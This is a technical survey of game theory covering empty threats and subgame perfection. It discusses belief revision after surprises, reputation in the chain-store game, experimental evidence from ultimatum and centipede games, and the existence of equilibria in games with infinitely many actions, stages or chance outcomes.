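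Halpern illustrates Stalnaker's result with a game in which Ann and Bob always receive equal payoffs. Ann can end the game with 2 each. If she continues, Bob can end it with 1 each. If he continues, Ann chooses between 0 each and 3 each. By backward induction, both continue and get 3. But if Ann expects Bob to end the game after she continues, she does best to end it herself and take 2. Bob expects her to do so. If she surprised him by continuing, he would no longer be sure that she would choose 3 over 0, so he could reasonably end the game and take 1 rather than risk getting 0.

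Ann would in fact choose the 3, and each player's plan is rational given what that player would believe when they had to act. Rationality is also common knowledge at the start. The players still end up with 2 instead of 3, because Ann correctly predicts how Bob would react to being surprised.

Halpern shows that Aumann and Stalnaker differ in how they interpret "if the player were to reach this node, the player would be rational there". Aumann judges the choice by the player's original knowledge. Stalnaker judges it by what the player would believe after learning that play had reached the node, which may differ from what the player originally knew. In Stalnaker's *Belief revision in games* (1998), the rationality of a choice depends partly on the player's policy for revising beliefs after surprising information. Debra Holt finds that the method of revision determines which equilibrium the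 players reach and can even lead them to an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Stalnaker also objects to treating beliefs about other players as knowledge. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, he points out that in a model where nobody can have a false belief, no belief ever needs revising. But Ann's surprising move has shown Bob that one of his beliefs is false.

A stronger assumption rules out Stalnaker's example. Suppose it is common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally from now on, at every node and whatever has happened before. Bob must then expect Ann to choose the 3, so he continues, and so does she. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such players as treating each node as the start of a new game. The assumption is coherent and supports subgame perfection, but it requires players to ignore evidence about one another that they might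 reasonably want to use.

Aumann's 1998 paper shows that a weaker assumption is enough in the centipede game. Players need only be rational at the nodes that play actually reaches, given what they know when they get there, and this must be common knowledge at the start. Suppose play might get beyond Ann's first move, and consider the last node it can reach. Whoever moves just before that node knows that the other player will go out there, and would do better by going out first. So play cannot reach that node, and Ann must go out at once. Aumann stresses that this argument does not depend on what anyone would do at an unreached node. It does depend on the payoffs of the centipede game, and in other games the same assumption does not always lead to the backward-induction outcome.

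The dispute has little bearing on the original entry game. The entrant has to predict only one choice by the incumbent, which has not yet done anything surprising, and the incumbent has nobody left to predict once it moves. Doubts about rationality matter more when the player who made the unexpected move will move again.

### The chain-store paradox and reputation

In the original version of Selten's 1978 chain-store game, the incumbent chain moves repeatedly, across 20 towns. With the same payoffs as in the two-town version (5 million without entry, 2 million for accommodating, nothing for fighting), backward induction leads the chain to accommodate everywhere and earn 40 million. If it could scare off all later entrants by fighting the first three, it would earn 85 million.

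Selten accepted the logic of backward induction here but did not find it a convincing guide to behaviour. He wrote that in the chain's position he would try deterrence and would be very surprised if it failed. To apply backward induction, the eleventh entrant must be certain that the chain will accommodate, even after watching it fight all ten earlier entrants.

In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained deterrence by making entrants slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. Suppose that with probability $\varepsilon$ the chain is "tough", meaning it likes fighting and always fights. Otherwise it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs above. Entrants can't tell which kind they face. As in the original entry game, each entrant gets 1 if it enters and the chain accommodates, −1 if it enters and the chain fights, and 0 if it stays out.

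Suppose there are two towns and $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. An ordinary chain accommodates in the last town, so the entrant there stays out only if it thinks the chain is tough with probability at least 1/2. If the first entrant comes in, an ordinary chain that accommodates reveals its type and earns $2 + 2 = 4$ over the two towns. It can't accommodate with certainty in equilibrium, because fighting would then convince the second entrant that the chain was tough, and the chain would earn $0 + 5 = 5$. It can't fight with certainty either, because the second entrant would then learn nothing from a fight and would come in, and the chain would earn only $0 + 2 = 2$.

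The ordinary chain therefore fights with some probability $f$ between 0 and 1. After a fight, the second entrant must be indifferent, so

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)f} = \frac12, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the second entrant then stays out with probability 2/3, the ordinary chain expects $\frac23 \cdot 5 + \frac13 \cdot 2 = 4$ from fighting, the same as from accommodating. The first entrant faces a fight with total probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)f = 2\varepsilon$, so it stays out if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/4. With only one town, the entrant would stay out only if the chain were tough with probability above 1/2.

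Each additional town halves this threshold, so with $n$ towns left the next entrant stays out if the probability that the chain is tough is above $1/2^n$. A 1% chance is enough to keep the first 14 of 20 entrants out. The ordinary chain's threat to fight them is no longer empty, because accommodating would reveal its true payoffs and lead later entrants to come in.

This explains Selten's intuition by changing the game. A fight no longer contradicts the entrants' assumptions, because they already allowed for a chain that likes fighting. Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, objects that the tough chain is rational and merely has different preferences. Rothe adds that an outside observer would find it hard to specify the possible kinds of unusual player, and their probabilities, before seeing any data.

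### Allowing for surprises without explaining them

Rothe's alternative treats a deviation as evidence of irrationality but makes no assumption about what an irrational player would do next. The other players then face ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which they can't assign probabilities. They are also extremely cautious. If they think an opponent is irrational with probability $\varepsilon$, they choose an action $a$ to maximise

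$$(1-\varepsilon)\,u(a, \text{rational play}) + \varepsilon \min_{t} u(a, t),$$

where $t$ ranges over everything the opponent might do.

In one of Rothe's examples, player 2 can take a sure payoff of 4 or continue to a simultaneous game, in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | −99, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 gets a sure 4 by stopping and at most 3 by continuing, so continuing is a clear mistake. After it, L is still better than R for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so under subgame perfection player 1 expects L and chooses T. But T risks 99 on the rationality of a player who has just acted irrationally, and Rothe's cautious player 1 chooses B.

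In the centipede game, the same caution supports backward induction. If Bob lets the game continue, he expects a rational Ann to go out at her second move, which would leave him with 3. If she is irrational, he fears the worst, which is also 3. Either way, he prefers to take the 4. He no longer hopes to profit from Ann's mistakes, as he did in the earlier case where he doubted her rationality.

Caution also makes some empty threats effective. In the original entry game, an entrant who thinks the incumbent is irrational with probability $\varepsilon$ values entry at $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, and stays out if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/2. Rothe concedes that complete aversion to uncertainty is an extreme assumption. People may also make mistakes in predictable ways, which would justify more definite beliefs about them.

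Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, instead requires players to treat every one of their information sets as possible, though perhaps extremely unlikely. Let $\mu(\cdot \mid I)$ be a player's belief about the others' strategies at information set $I$. A perturbation of these beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions $p^1, p^2, \dots$ over the others' strategies. Each gives positive probability to strategies that allow play to reach $I$, for every $I$ where the player moves, and conditional on $I$ the sequence converges to $\mu(\cdot \mid I)$. A strategy $s_i$ is structurally rational if, for some perturbation,

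$$U_i(s_i, p^k) \ge U_i(t_i, p^k) \quad \text{for every strategy } t_i \text{ and every } k.$$

Suppose Ann can stop and get 2, or let Bob move. If Bob stops, she also gets 2. If he continues, she can choose between 4 and 3. She is certain that Bob would stop, so both of her first moves are worth 2 to her. But if there is any chance that he would continue, she does better to let him move and then take the 4. This is her only structurally rational plan. If she got less than 2 when Bob stopped, only stopping at her first move would be structurally rational, because the chance that he would continue can be as small as we like.

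The trembles resemble Selten's, but different perturbations of the same beliefs can justify different strategies. The player therefore needs no particular theory of how surprises arise. Structural rationality implies a weak form of sequential rationality, which requires the player to choose optimally only at information sets that the player's own strategy does not rule out.

Siniscalchi mainly aims to make beliefs off the path measurable. In the earlier game, Ann can take an outside option worth 2 to each player, or go in and choose B or S simultaneously with Bob. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, she stays out because both would choose S after entry. An experimenter who wants to check whether Bob expects S from Ann could offer him a bet on it once she goes in, but in this equilibrium she never goes in. If Bob has to bet before the game, he expects Ann to stay out and the bet to be called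 off, so he has no reason to prefer one bet to another.

The proposed experiment works as follows:

1. Each player privately reports a complete strategy and chooses a bet. Bob, for example, can bet that Ann would choose S after going in, or take a fixed prize that he receives only if her reported strategy goes in.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random, who then actually plays the game. The experimenter carries out the other players' reported strategies.
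3. The selected player receives one of three prizes, each with equal chance: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus if their actual play matched their report.

The bets depend on reported strategies, which the experimenter always sees in full, even the parts that are never played. A structurally rational Bob allows for a tiny chance that Ann will go in, so he strictly prefers the bet he thinks is better. The bonus gives Ann a reason to report her real plan. By varying the fixed prize, the experimenter can find out how likely Bob thinks S is. Siniscalchi shows that ordinary sequential rationality would not be enough, because Bob could then be indifferent between the bets. The method therefore reveals people's beliefs only if they take unlikely events seriously.

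Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, questions whether a theory of rational play needs these beliefs at all. In the paper's model, a state describes what actually happens, not a full strategy for each player. Players have beliefs only when they actually move. They then consider what would follow from each available action, and they are rational if they don't believe that another action would certainly be better. The model doesn't specify what anyone would do at a node that play doesn't reach.

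In one of his examples, from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, players 1 and 2 each get 1 if neither deviates. If either deviates, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of them did. Player 1 would get 3 from deviating if player 3 chose R and 0 if player 3 chose L, and the reverse holds for player 2. Both can rationally stay put if player 1 expects L and player 2 expects R. One of them must be wrong, but neither will find out, because player 3 never moves. If both expected the same plan from player 3, even a random one, at least one of them would expect 1.5 or more from deviating, so that player would deviate. Player 3 does best when neither deviates, and so has good reason not to reveal its choice in advance.

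This approach avoids the question of what to believe after a surprise, but it does little to rule out empty threats. Bonanno proves that in perfect-information games where no player moves more than once, rational players with correct beliefs and no uncertainty can produce exactly the plays that result from pure-strategy Nash equilibria. In the entry game, an entrant who expects a price war therefore stays out, so its mistaken expectation is never tested.

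### Empty threats in the laboratory

Experiments with real money can show whether people expect others to choose rationally. But a choice that looks irrational may reflect a motive that the payoffs don't include, such as a wish to punish. Looking first at players who move last helps, because they don't need to predict anyone else's choices.

In the ultimatum game the responder moves last, and selfish responders should accept any positive offer. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in 2004. Proposers offered about 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected about 16% of offers. These rejections are mainly evidence about preferences, because a responder who turns down money hasn't mispredicted anyone else's move. Rejections were rarer at higher stakes when Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India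 with sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees. At the highest stakes, responders rejected only one of 24 offers.

In 1994, Randolph Beard and Richard Beil tested whether people trust others to act out of self-interest. Player A could take a safe $9.75, leaving B with $3, or let B decide. B could then choose $5, which gave A $10, or $4.75, which gave A only $3. A selfish B would take the $5, and B had no obvious reason to punish A, whose trust had made B better off. Yet 66% of the 35 people in A's role took the safe payment. Their choice was reasonable, because trusting B raises A's expected payoff only if B chooses the $5 with a probability above $6.75/7$, or about 96%, and only 10 of the 12 Bs who had the chance did so.

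Beard and Beil also ran a treatment in which the harmful choice cost B $2 instead of 25 cents. 47% of the As still played safe, although every B who got to move chose the larger payoff. When B's original payoffs were kept but A's safe payment was cut to $7, only 20% played safe. A's choice therefore depended on both how much the harmful choice would cost B and how much A stood to lose by trusting B. Subgame perfection predicts trust in all of these treatments, because it assumes that A is certain of B's choice.

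Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a closer counterpart of the entry game with students at the University of Virginia, which they published in 2001. The first player could choose a safe option, for payoffs of 70 cents and 60 cents, the first player's first. Otherwise the second player could accept, for 90 and 50, or punish. Punishment always left the first player with 60 but cost the second player a different amount in each version:

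| Payoffs after punishment | First player chose the safe option | Second player punished | Second player accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10 | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| 60, 48 | 32% | 32% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of all pairs. In both versions, punishing costs the second player money, so the threat is empty if that player cares only about money. Nobody punished when it cost 40 cents, but almost half of the second players who got to move did when it cost 2 cents.

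Some of that punishment may have been carelessness, since it cost the second player only 2 cents. Goeree and Holt's results from a similar game help separate carelessness from retaliation. In that game the safe option paid 80 and 50, so the second player gained when the first player took the risk and had no reason to retaliate. The second player could then accept, for payoffs of 90 and 70, or choose payoffs of 20 and 68. A quarter of the second players who got to move still chose the lower payoff. The higher rate of punishment in the first game suggests that many people there wanted to retaliate, although the two games also differ in other ways.

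First players responded sensibly to both risks. In the second game, 52% took the safe 80 cents, and given how second players behaved, taking the risk was worth only about 73 cents on average. In the game where punishment was cheap, the risk was worth about 76 cents, compared with a safe 70, and most first players took the risk. The small amount of money a player would lose by carrying out a threat is therefore a poor guide to whether the threat is believable, because a mild taste for revenge or a lapse of attention can outweigh that loss.

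In a 2002 study, Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues tried to measure preferences and reasoning separately. Two players bargained over $5 for up to three rounds, and the sum halved after each rejected offer. By backward induction, a selfish proposer should offer about $1.25 at the start. Players offered other people $2.11 on average. They still offered $1.84 on average when they knew they faced a computer programmed to act selfishly, but that average fell to $1.22 after they were taught backward induction. In this experiment, unfamiliarity with backward induction accounted for more of the generosity than concern about how a human would feel or react.

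### Students and chess players in the centipede game

In experiments published in 1992, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had students in California play centipede games for real money. In the four-move version, a player could end the game at the first move with 40 cents, leaving the other player with 10. Each pass doubled both amounts and swapped who could take the larger one. Across all their versions, 37 of 662 games ended at the first move.

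In the four-move version, about 7% of first players took the money immediately. About a quarter of those who reached the last move passed, which cut their own payoff from $3.20 to $1.60 and raised the other player's from 80 cents to $6.40. A mistaken prediction can't explain those last passes, since nobody moves afterwards. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the data with a model in which players believe that about 5% of people are altruists who always pass. As in the chain-store game, selfish players then have a reason to imitate the unusual ones until near the end. To fit the data, the model also had to include some errors in players' actions and beliefs.

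Chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead, so they might end the game sooner than other people. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that 69% of the tournament players they recruited stopped at the first move, as did every grandmaster who moved first. In a laboratory experiment that also paired students with chess players, students stopped at the first move in 3% of games against other students but in 30% of games against chess players. The payoffs were the same and the students came from the same population, so the difference probably reflects what they expected of their opponents. Chess players also stopped much less often against students than against each other.

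Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff got a very different result in 2011. Only about 4% of their chess players stopped at the first move, and none of the grandmasters did. They also had chess players play Race to 100, in which two people take turns adding small numbers to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. Players gain nothing by cooperating in this game, and a player who reasons backward from 100 can find a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. Many of the chess players found it, but those who did well were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

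The two studies leave it unclear how chess players usually play the centipede game, but Levitt and colleagues' comparison shows that passing is poor evidence that someone can't reason backward. A person may follow the argument and still pass, either because they care about the other player's payoff or because they expect the other player to pass too. If others pass often enough, passing is also the selfish best response. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, about 62% of second players passed when they had the chance. A first player who passed once and planned to take the money at their next move could expect $0.38 \cdot 0.20 + 0.62 \cdot 1.60$, or about $1.07, compared with 40 cents from stopping at once.

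## Infinitely many actions or stages: when a credible plan exists

Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one equilibrium in which players best respond at every point in the game. A game with infinitely many actions may have none. Suppose the entrant gets 0 from staying out and −1 from coming in, and that after entry the incumbent picks any number $x$ with $0 \le x < 1$ and receives $x$. Staying out is best for the entrant whatever the incumbent plans, so every profile in which it stays out is a Nash equilibrium. None of these equilibria is subgame perfect, because after entry the incumbent could always get more by picking a larger number, such as $(1+x)/2$. Randomising doesn't help, since the expected payoff is still below 1 and some number above it is always available.

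The entrant would stay out here even without a threat. The best-response requirement rules out this sensible prediction only because the incumbent has no best choice in a subgame that play never reaches.

Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, find the same problem in the ultimatum game if player 1 can claim any real number strictly between 0 and 100. If player 1 can also claim 0 or 100, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which player 1 claims 100 and player 2 accepts every claim. The game with ten indivisible units had a second equilibrium, in which player 2 rejected only a claim to all ten. If player 2 rejected only a claim of 100 here, player 1 would have no best claim, because there is no largest number below 100. Whether player 1 has a best claim therefore depends on how player 2 responds to a claim of 100, when player 2 gets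 nothing either way.

Apt and Simon prove that a game with perfect information and no infinite paths has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever it has finitely many outcomes, even if players have infinitely many actions.

### Settling for almost the best

One repair is to accept plans that are nearly best. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) defines a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium as one that meets this condition in every subgame. The opening example has such an equilibrium for every positive ε, because an incumbent that picks 0.99 is within 0.01 of anything it could get, and numbers closer to 1 work for smaller ε. If the incumbent could pick any positive number, however large, no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium would exist.

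The tolerance also lets in any empty threat that costs less than ε to carry out. For a single threat with a fixed cost, a small enough ε solves this. But in a game with infinitely many stages, a player can spread the cost of a threat so thinly that no positive ε excludes it. Suppose two players take turns, starting with player 1, and each can stop the game or continue:

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
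|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops | −2 | 1 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 0 |

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the players randomise. Player 2 can always get 1 by stopping, but does better to wait if there is any chance that player 1 will stop later. So player 2 stops at a given turn only if player 1 would never stop afterwards. But then player 2 would be sure to stop eventually, and player 1 would rather stop first and lose 1 than lose 2. This contradiction means that player 2 never stops in equilibrium. Player 1 can then safely continue forever, which leaves player 2 with 0, so player 2 would do better to stop and get 1.

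Now suppose player 1 always stops, and player 2 stops with probability ε at each turn. If player 1 never stopped, player 2 would eventually do so with probability 1, so player 1 does best to stop at once. Player 2 would prefer to wait for player 1, but stopping with probability ε lowers player 2's payoff by only ε. These strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε between 0 and 1. The equilibrium rests on an empty threat, because stopping is against player 2's interest at every turn.

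### Finitely many actions, then infinitely many

That game lacks continuity at infinity, since stopping matters as much after a billion turns as at the start. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, cite a 2003 counterexample by Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille to show that without this condition a game may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even with finitely many actions. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1983 that an equilibrium of this kind does exist when the game is continuous at infinity and has finitely many actions at each stage.

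A proof of this type cuts the game off after stage $m$ and fixes arbitrary play from there on. Let $w^m$ be the most that anything after stage $m$ can change a player's payoff. In a typical lemma, *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) shows that a perfect Bayesian ε-equilibrium of the shortened game is a perfect Bayesian $(\varepsilon + w^m)$-equilibrium of the infinite one. The shortened game is finite, so it has an exact equilibrium, and $w^m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. Because each stage has finitely many actions, we can choose a sequence of ever longer games whose equilibrium strategies converge after every history. The limit is an exact equilibrium of the infinite game.

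Backward induction needs more care when a stage has infinitely many actions, because a player may have no best choice. Christopher Harris in 1985, and Martin Hellwig and Wolfgang Leininger in 1987, proved that a game with perfect information and no chance moves has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium if payoffs are continuous and the set of available actions is compact and changes continuously with the history. An interval is compact if it has finite length and includes both endpoints, so the incumbent's interval in the opening example is not compact. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, which guarantees the last player a best choice.

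The preceding player may still face a jump in payoff. In the ultimatum game, if player 2 rejects only a claim of 100, player 1's payoff rises towards 100 as the claim does, then drops to 0 when the claim reaches 100. He and Sun explain that we can get around this by delaying the tie-break, keeping the set of all equilibrium payoffs in each subgame instead of selecting one equilibrium. In pure strategies, the set after a claim of $x$ below 100 contains only $(x, 100-x)$, while the set after a claim of 100 contains both $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. As $x$ approaches 100, the payoffs approach $(100, 0)$. Because this limit is in the set at 100, player 1 has a best combination of a claim and a continuation, which is to claim 100 and have it accepted. Working back to the root in this way finds the possible equilibrium payoffs, and a second pass, forward from the root, selects strategies that produce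 them.

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger proved existence in 2016 for another formulation of games with perfect information and no chance moves.

### A chance move that stops being random

Chance moves can destroy these results. In 1995 Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson described a four-stage game with perfect information that has a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if players randomise. Erzo Luttmer and Thomas Mariotti followed in 2003 with a five-stage game that has none at all. He and Sun work through a version of it:

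1. Player 1 chooses $a_1$ between 0 and 1. Player 2 sees this and chooses $a_2$ between 0 and 1.
2. Chance draws $x$ from the uniform distribution between $-(2-a_1-a_2)$ and $2-a_1-a_2$.
3. Players 3 and 4 see everything and move in turn. If $x$ is negative, their best choices give players 1 and 2 payoffs of $(2a_1, a_2)$. If $x$ is positive, the payoffs are $(a_1, 2a_2)$. If $x$ is exactly 0, players 3 and 4 have several optimal plans.

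As long as $a_1 + a_2$ is below 2, the sign of $x$ acts as a fair coin that decides who gets the double payoff. Players 1 and 2 then have expected payoffs of $\frac32 a_1$ and $\frac32 a_2$, so both want to choose actions as close to 1 as possible. But if both choose exactly 1, $x$ is certain to be 0 and its sign can no longer serve as the coin. Players 3 and 4 can still randomise separately, but none of their optimal plans gives both player 1 and player 2 more than 1.

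Suppose player 1 chooses 1. Player 2 can get as close to $\frac32$ as they like by choosing just under 1, so they have a best choice only if choosing 1 gives them at least $\frac32$. Every optimal plan of players 3 and 4 that gives player 2 this much gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Player 1 would then do better by choosing 0.9, which gives them 1.35. Their payoff keeps rising as their choice gets closer to 1 from below, so they have no best choice.

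Harris, Reny and Robson restore the existence of equilibrium by adding public randomisation. Before each stage, everyone sees a random signal that does not affect payoffs, such as a published lottery number. Players 3 and 4 could then base their choices at $x = 0$ on a shared coin. This works for continuous games in which players also move simultaneously. Without the signal, such games may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if there are no chance moves. Harris and colleagues give an example with only two stages and two players moving in each, where only one player has a continuum of choices.

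But adding a signal changes the rules of the game. Myerson and Reny (2020) point out in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals* that it can create equilibria that are not even ε-equilibria of the original game.

He and Sun show that the game's own chance moves can replace the signal if they are atomless, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. For continuous games with simultaneous moves, their result requires an atomless chance move at every stage. With perfect information, chance need not move at every stage, and a pure equilibrium exists if every chance move is atomless.

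We can see why this helps by widening the interval for $x$ by some $\eta > 0$ at each end and changing the payoffs so that players 3 and 4 are indifferent whenever $x$ lies between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. If players 1 and 2 both choose 1, $x$ still varies, and players 3 and 4 can use its sign as a coin flip. Players 1 and 2 then each get $\frac32$ in equilibrium. Luttmer and Mariotti's game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though it violates the condition only when $a_1 = a_2 = 1$.

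Two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss need no such condition. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?*, prove that with perfect information and continuous payoffs, these games always have a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the chance moves. If one player is indifferent between two actions, the other is too, so the way a player breaks a tie affects neither player's payoff.

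### Best responses after almost every history

For continuous games, He and Sun require best responses after every history. They relax this requirement for games in which payoffs may jump as the outcome of a chance move changes, but not as actions change. In these games, a strategy profile counts as subgame perfect if, after almost all histories, no player can gain by deviating. The worry is that an empty threat could survive in the histories this definition leaves out.

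"Almost all" allows exceptions for a set of chance outcomes with probability zero, but not for any sequence of actions. Suppose that in the entry game chance draws the day's temperature after entry, and the incumbent plans to fight only if it is exactly 20 degrees. The definition permits this plan, although the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting on such a day. But the plan doesn't deter entry, because the probability of a fight is zero.

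The result would be different if the definition also ignored single actions. Suppose the entrant picks an opening price from an interval, and the incumbent plans to fight only if that price is exactly 20 dollars. The entrant can choose 20 dollars for certain, so this threat could keep it from charging that price even if it would like to. The definition by He and Sun rules out the threat.

This reasoning also depends on their assumption that, whatever the players have done, the distribution of each chance move has a density relative to one fixed atomless distribution. No player can then shift probability onto an outcome that the definition ignores. Players can do this in Luttmer and Mariotti's game, where $x = 0$ has probability zero unless the first two players both choose 1, in which case it is certain.

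An earlier draft, He and Sun's *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015), applies the theory to an oligopoly in which firms see a random demand shock each period and prices depend on past output. This oligopoly resembles the market with delayed demand that led Selten to subgame perfection.

### Signals that have probability zero

With imperfect information, players need beliefs, which Kreps and Wilson derived from strategies that give every action positive probability. A player with a continuum of actions has no such strategy. At most ten actions can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all but countably many must have probability zero. Bayes' rule then often gives 0/0, even on the equilibrium path. *Perfect regular equilibrium*, a 2018 paper on games with observed actions, replaces Bayes' rule with a more general kind of conditional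 probability. This determines beliefs after almost every signal, but a deviation can lead to a signal after which beliefs are not determined.

Finite approximations of a game can have equilibrium payoffs that differ substantially from those of the original, even when the approximation is very fine. In an example by Myerson and Reny, chance picks $\theta = 1$ with probability 1/4 and $\theta = 2$ otherwise, while player 1 picks $x$ between 0 and 1 without seeing $\theta$. Player 2 sees only $x^\theta$ and guesses $\theta$. Player 2 wants to be right, and player 1 wants the guess to be 1. If $x$ must come from a finite grid, player 1 can pick the largest grid point below 1. Its square root is not on the grid, so when player 2 sees this number, he knows that $\theta = 1$. Player 1 therefore gets at least 1/4 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however fine the grid. In the original game, player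 1 can also pick the square root, and gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium.

Another test requires only that strategies give every small interval of actions positive probability. Suppose chance draws $\theta$ between 0 and 1, player 1 sees it and picks $x$, and player 2 sees both and picks $y$. Both players get 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. If each player picks at random and ignores what came before, every interval has positive probability. Player 2 ought to match after $x = \theta$, but that event has probability zero, so the test does not restrict player 2's choice there. The players get 0, although every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them 1.

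Myerson and Reny instead begin with sets of signals that have positive probability. A profile $b$ is a conditional ε-equilibrium if

$$U_i(c_i, b_{-i} \mid Z) \le U_i(b \mid Z) + \varepsilon$$

for every player $i$, every set $Z$ of signals that $i$ receives with positive probability, and every strategy $c_i$ that differs from $b_i$ only from then on. This is stricter than an ordinary ε-equilibrium. If the entrant comes in with probability 0.001, a plan to fight costs the incumbent only 0.001 from the start of the game, but it costs 1 conditional on entry.

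The test for unexpected moves uses trembles that together reach every action, though no single tremble reaches them all. For each whole number $n$ and each finite set $F$ of actions, one strategy follows the plan with probability $1 - 1/n$ and otherwise picks at random from the available actions in $F$. As $n$ grows and $F$ takes in more actions, each action eventually has positive probability. These strategies form a net, which generalises a sequence.

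Chance has to tremble too. Suppose player 2 sees a number between 0 and 1. Chance picks the number if player 1 made the choice that is best for player 1 in every case, and otherwise player 1 picks it. Chance picks any particular number, such as 0.3, with probability zero, so if only player 1 trembles, player 2 must conclude on seeing 0.3 that player 1 picked it. The same holds for every other number, so player 2 would always infer a mistake, despite knowing beforehand that player 1 almost never makes one.

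A perfect conditional ε-equilibrium is a strategy profile that a net of profiles approaches. Each profile in the net must be a conditional ε-equilibrium given its own slightly altered chance moves, and the net must eventually give positive probability to each action and to almost every outcome of chance. Myerson and Reny prove that these equilibria exist in a large class of games they call regular projective games. In ordinary finite games, the profiles that are perfect conditional ε-equilibria for every positive ε are exactly the sequential equilibrium strategies. Every perfect conditional ε-equilibrium is also a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, except possibly in subgames that no strategies can reach with positive probability.

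Trembles in chance moves can also support strange threats. In another of their examples, chance draws $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ independently and uniformly between −1 and 3. Player 1 sees $\theta_1$ and chooses 1 or −1. Player 2 sees only player 1's choice and then also chooses 1 or −1. Player 1 wants the two choices to match, and player 2's payoff is $\theta_2$ times player 2's own choice. Since $\theta_2$ averages 1 and neither player learns anything about it, player 2 should choose 1, and so should player 1.

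Yet in one perfect conditional ε-equilibrium, player 2 plans to answer 1 with −1, and player 1 almost always chooses −1. The trembles give a little extra probability to $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = -1$, and player 1 chooses 1 only when $\theta_1 = -1$. Player 2 therefore concludes from a choice of 1 that $\theta_2 = -1$. Myerson and Reny suggest restricting how chance may tremble. For example, requiring the two numbers to tremble independently removes this equilibrium.

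### Noise as a condition for exact equilibrium

Myerson and Reny keep ε positive because exact equilibria may not exist. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, illustrate this with a game essentially due to Eric van Damme and Alejandro Manelli. Ann privately learns whether her type $t$ is 1 or −1, each equally likely, and sends Bob a number $a$ between −1 and 1. Bob sees $a$ and chooses $b$ to be 1 or −1. Ann gets $-|t - b + a|$ and Bob gets $ab$, so Bob matches the sign of $a$. Ann wants $b$ to equal $t$ and $a$ to be as close to 0 as possible.

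If she sends $0.01t$, Bob chooses $b = t$ and she gets −0.01. If she sends $0.001t$, she gets −0.001. But if she sends 0 whatever her type, Bob can't tell the types apart, and she gets −1 on average. Myerson and Reny call this strategic entanglement. The players coordinate through ever finer details of earlier play, and these details vanish in the limit. Myerson and Reny therefore take limits of the probabilities of outcomes instead of limits of strategies, and there may be no strategies that produce those limits.

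The game does have Nash equilibria, but they rely on an empty threat. In one, Ann sends $t/2$, and Bob would toss a coin after any signal closer to 0. Ann would then lose about 1 on average by sending a tiny signal, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium, so she avoids tiny signals. The threat is empty because Bob would do better to match the sign of any signal other than 0. Once we require him to respond optimally to every signal, no equilibrium is left.

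Greinecker and colleagues attribute such failures to abrupt changes in information. Ann's signal reveals her type at any size above 0 but reveals nothing at 0. They therefore require noise, meaning that each signal's distribution must have a density relative to a fixed distribution, and this density must change continuously with earlier actions. Payoffs must also be continuous in actions, and the sets of available actions must be compact. The noise condition excludes games in which players perfectly observe a choice from a continuum, so it doesn't cover Ann's message to Bob or the infinite ultimatum game. Fabbri and Moroni likewise find that any amount of independent noise in players' observations guarantees that trembling-hand equilibria exist in many infinite games.

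With noise, we can focus testing on sets of information sets that strategies can reach with positive probability and that leave some room around each past action. A sequential equilibrium is then a limit of strategy profiles that reach all such sets. As the profiles approach the limit, for every positive ε, players must eventually be within ε of their best response at each set. Unlike Myerson and Reny's limits, a sequential equilibrium defined this way always comes from actual strategies.

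To prove existence, Greinecker and colleagues start with strategies that give every open set of actions positive probability. For each period $t$ in which a player moves, they force the player to follow such a strategy until period $t$ with probability $1/n^t$. With the remaining probability, the player chooses freely. The resulting game has a Nash equilibrium. At any point a player might reach, the probability that the player is still being forced is at most $1/n$, so with payoffs between 0 and 1, the player's expected payoff is within $1/n$ of that from a best response. Letting $n$ grow gives a sequential equilibrium.

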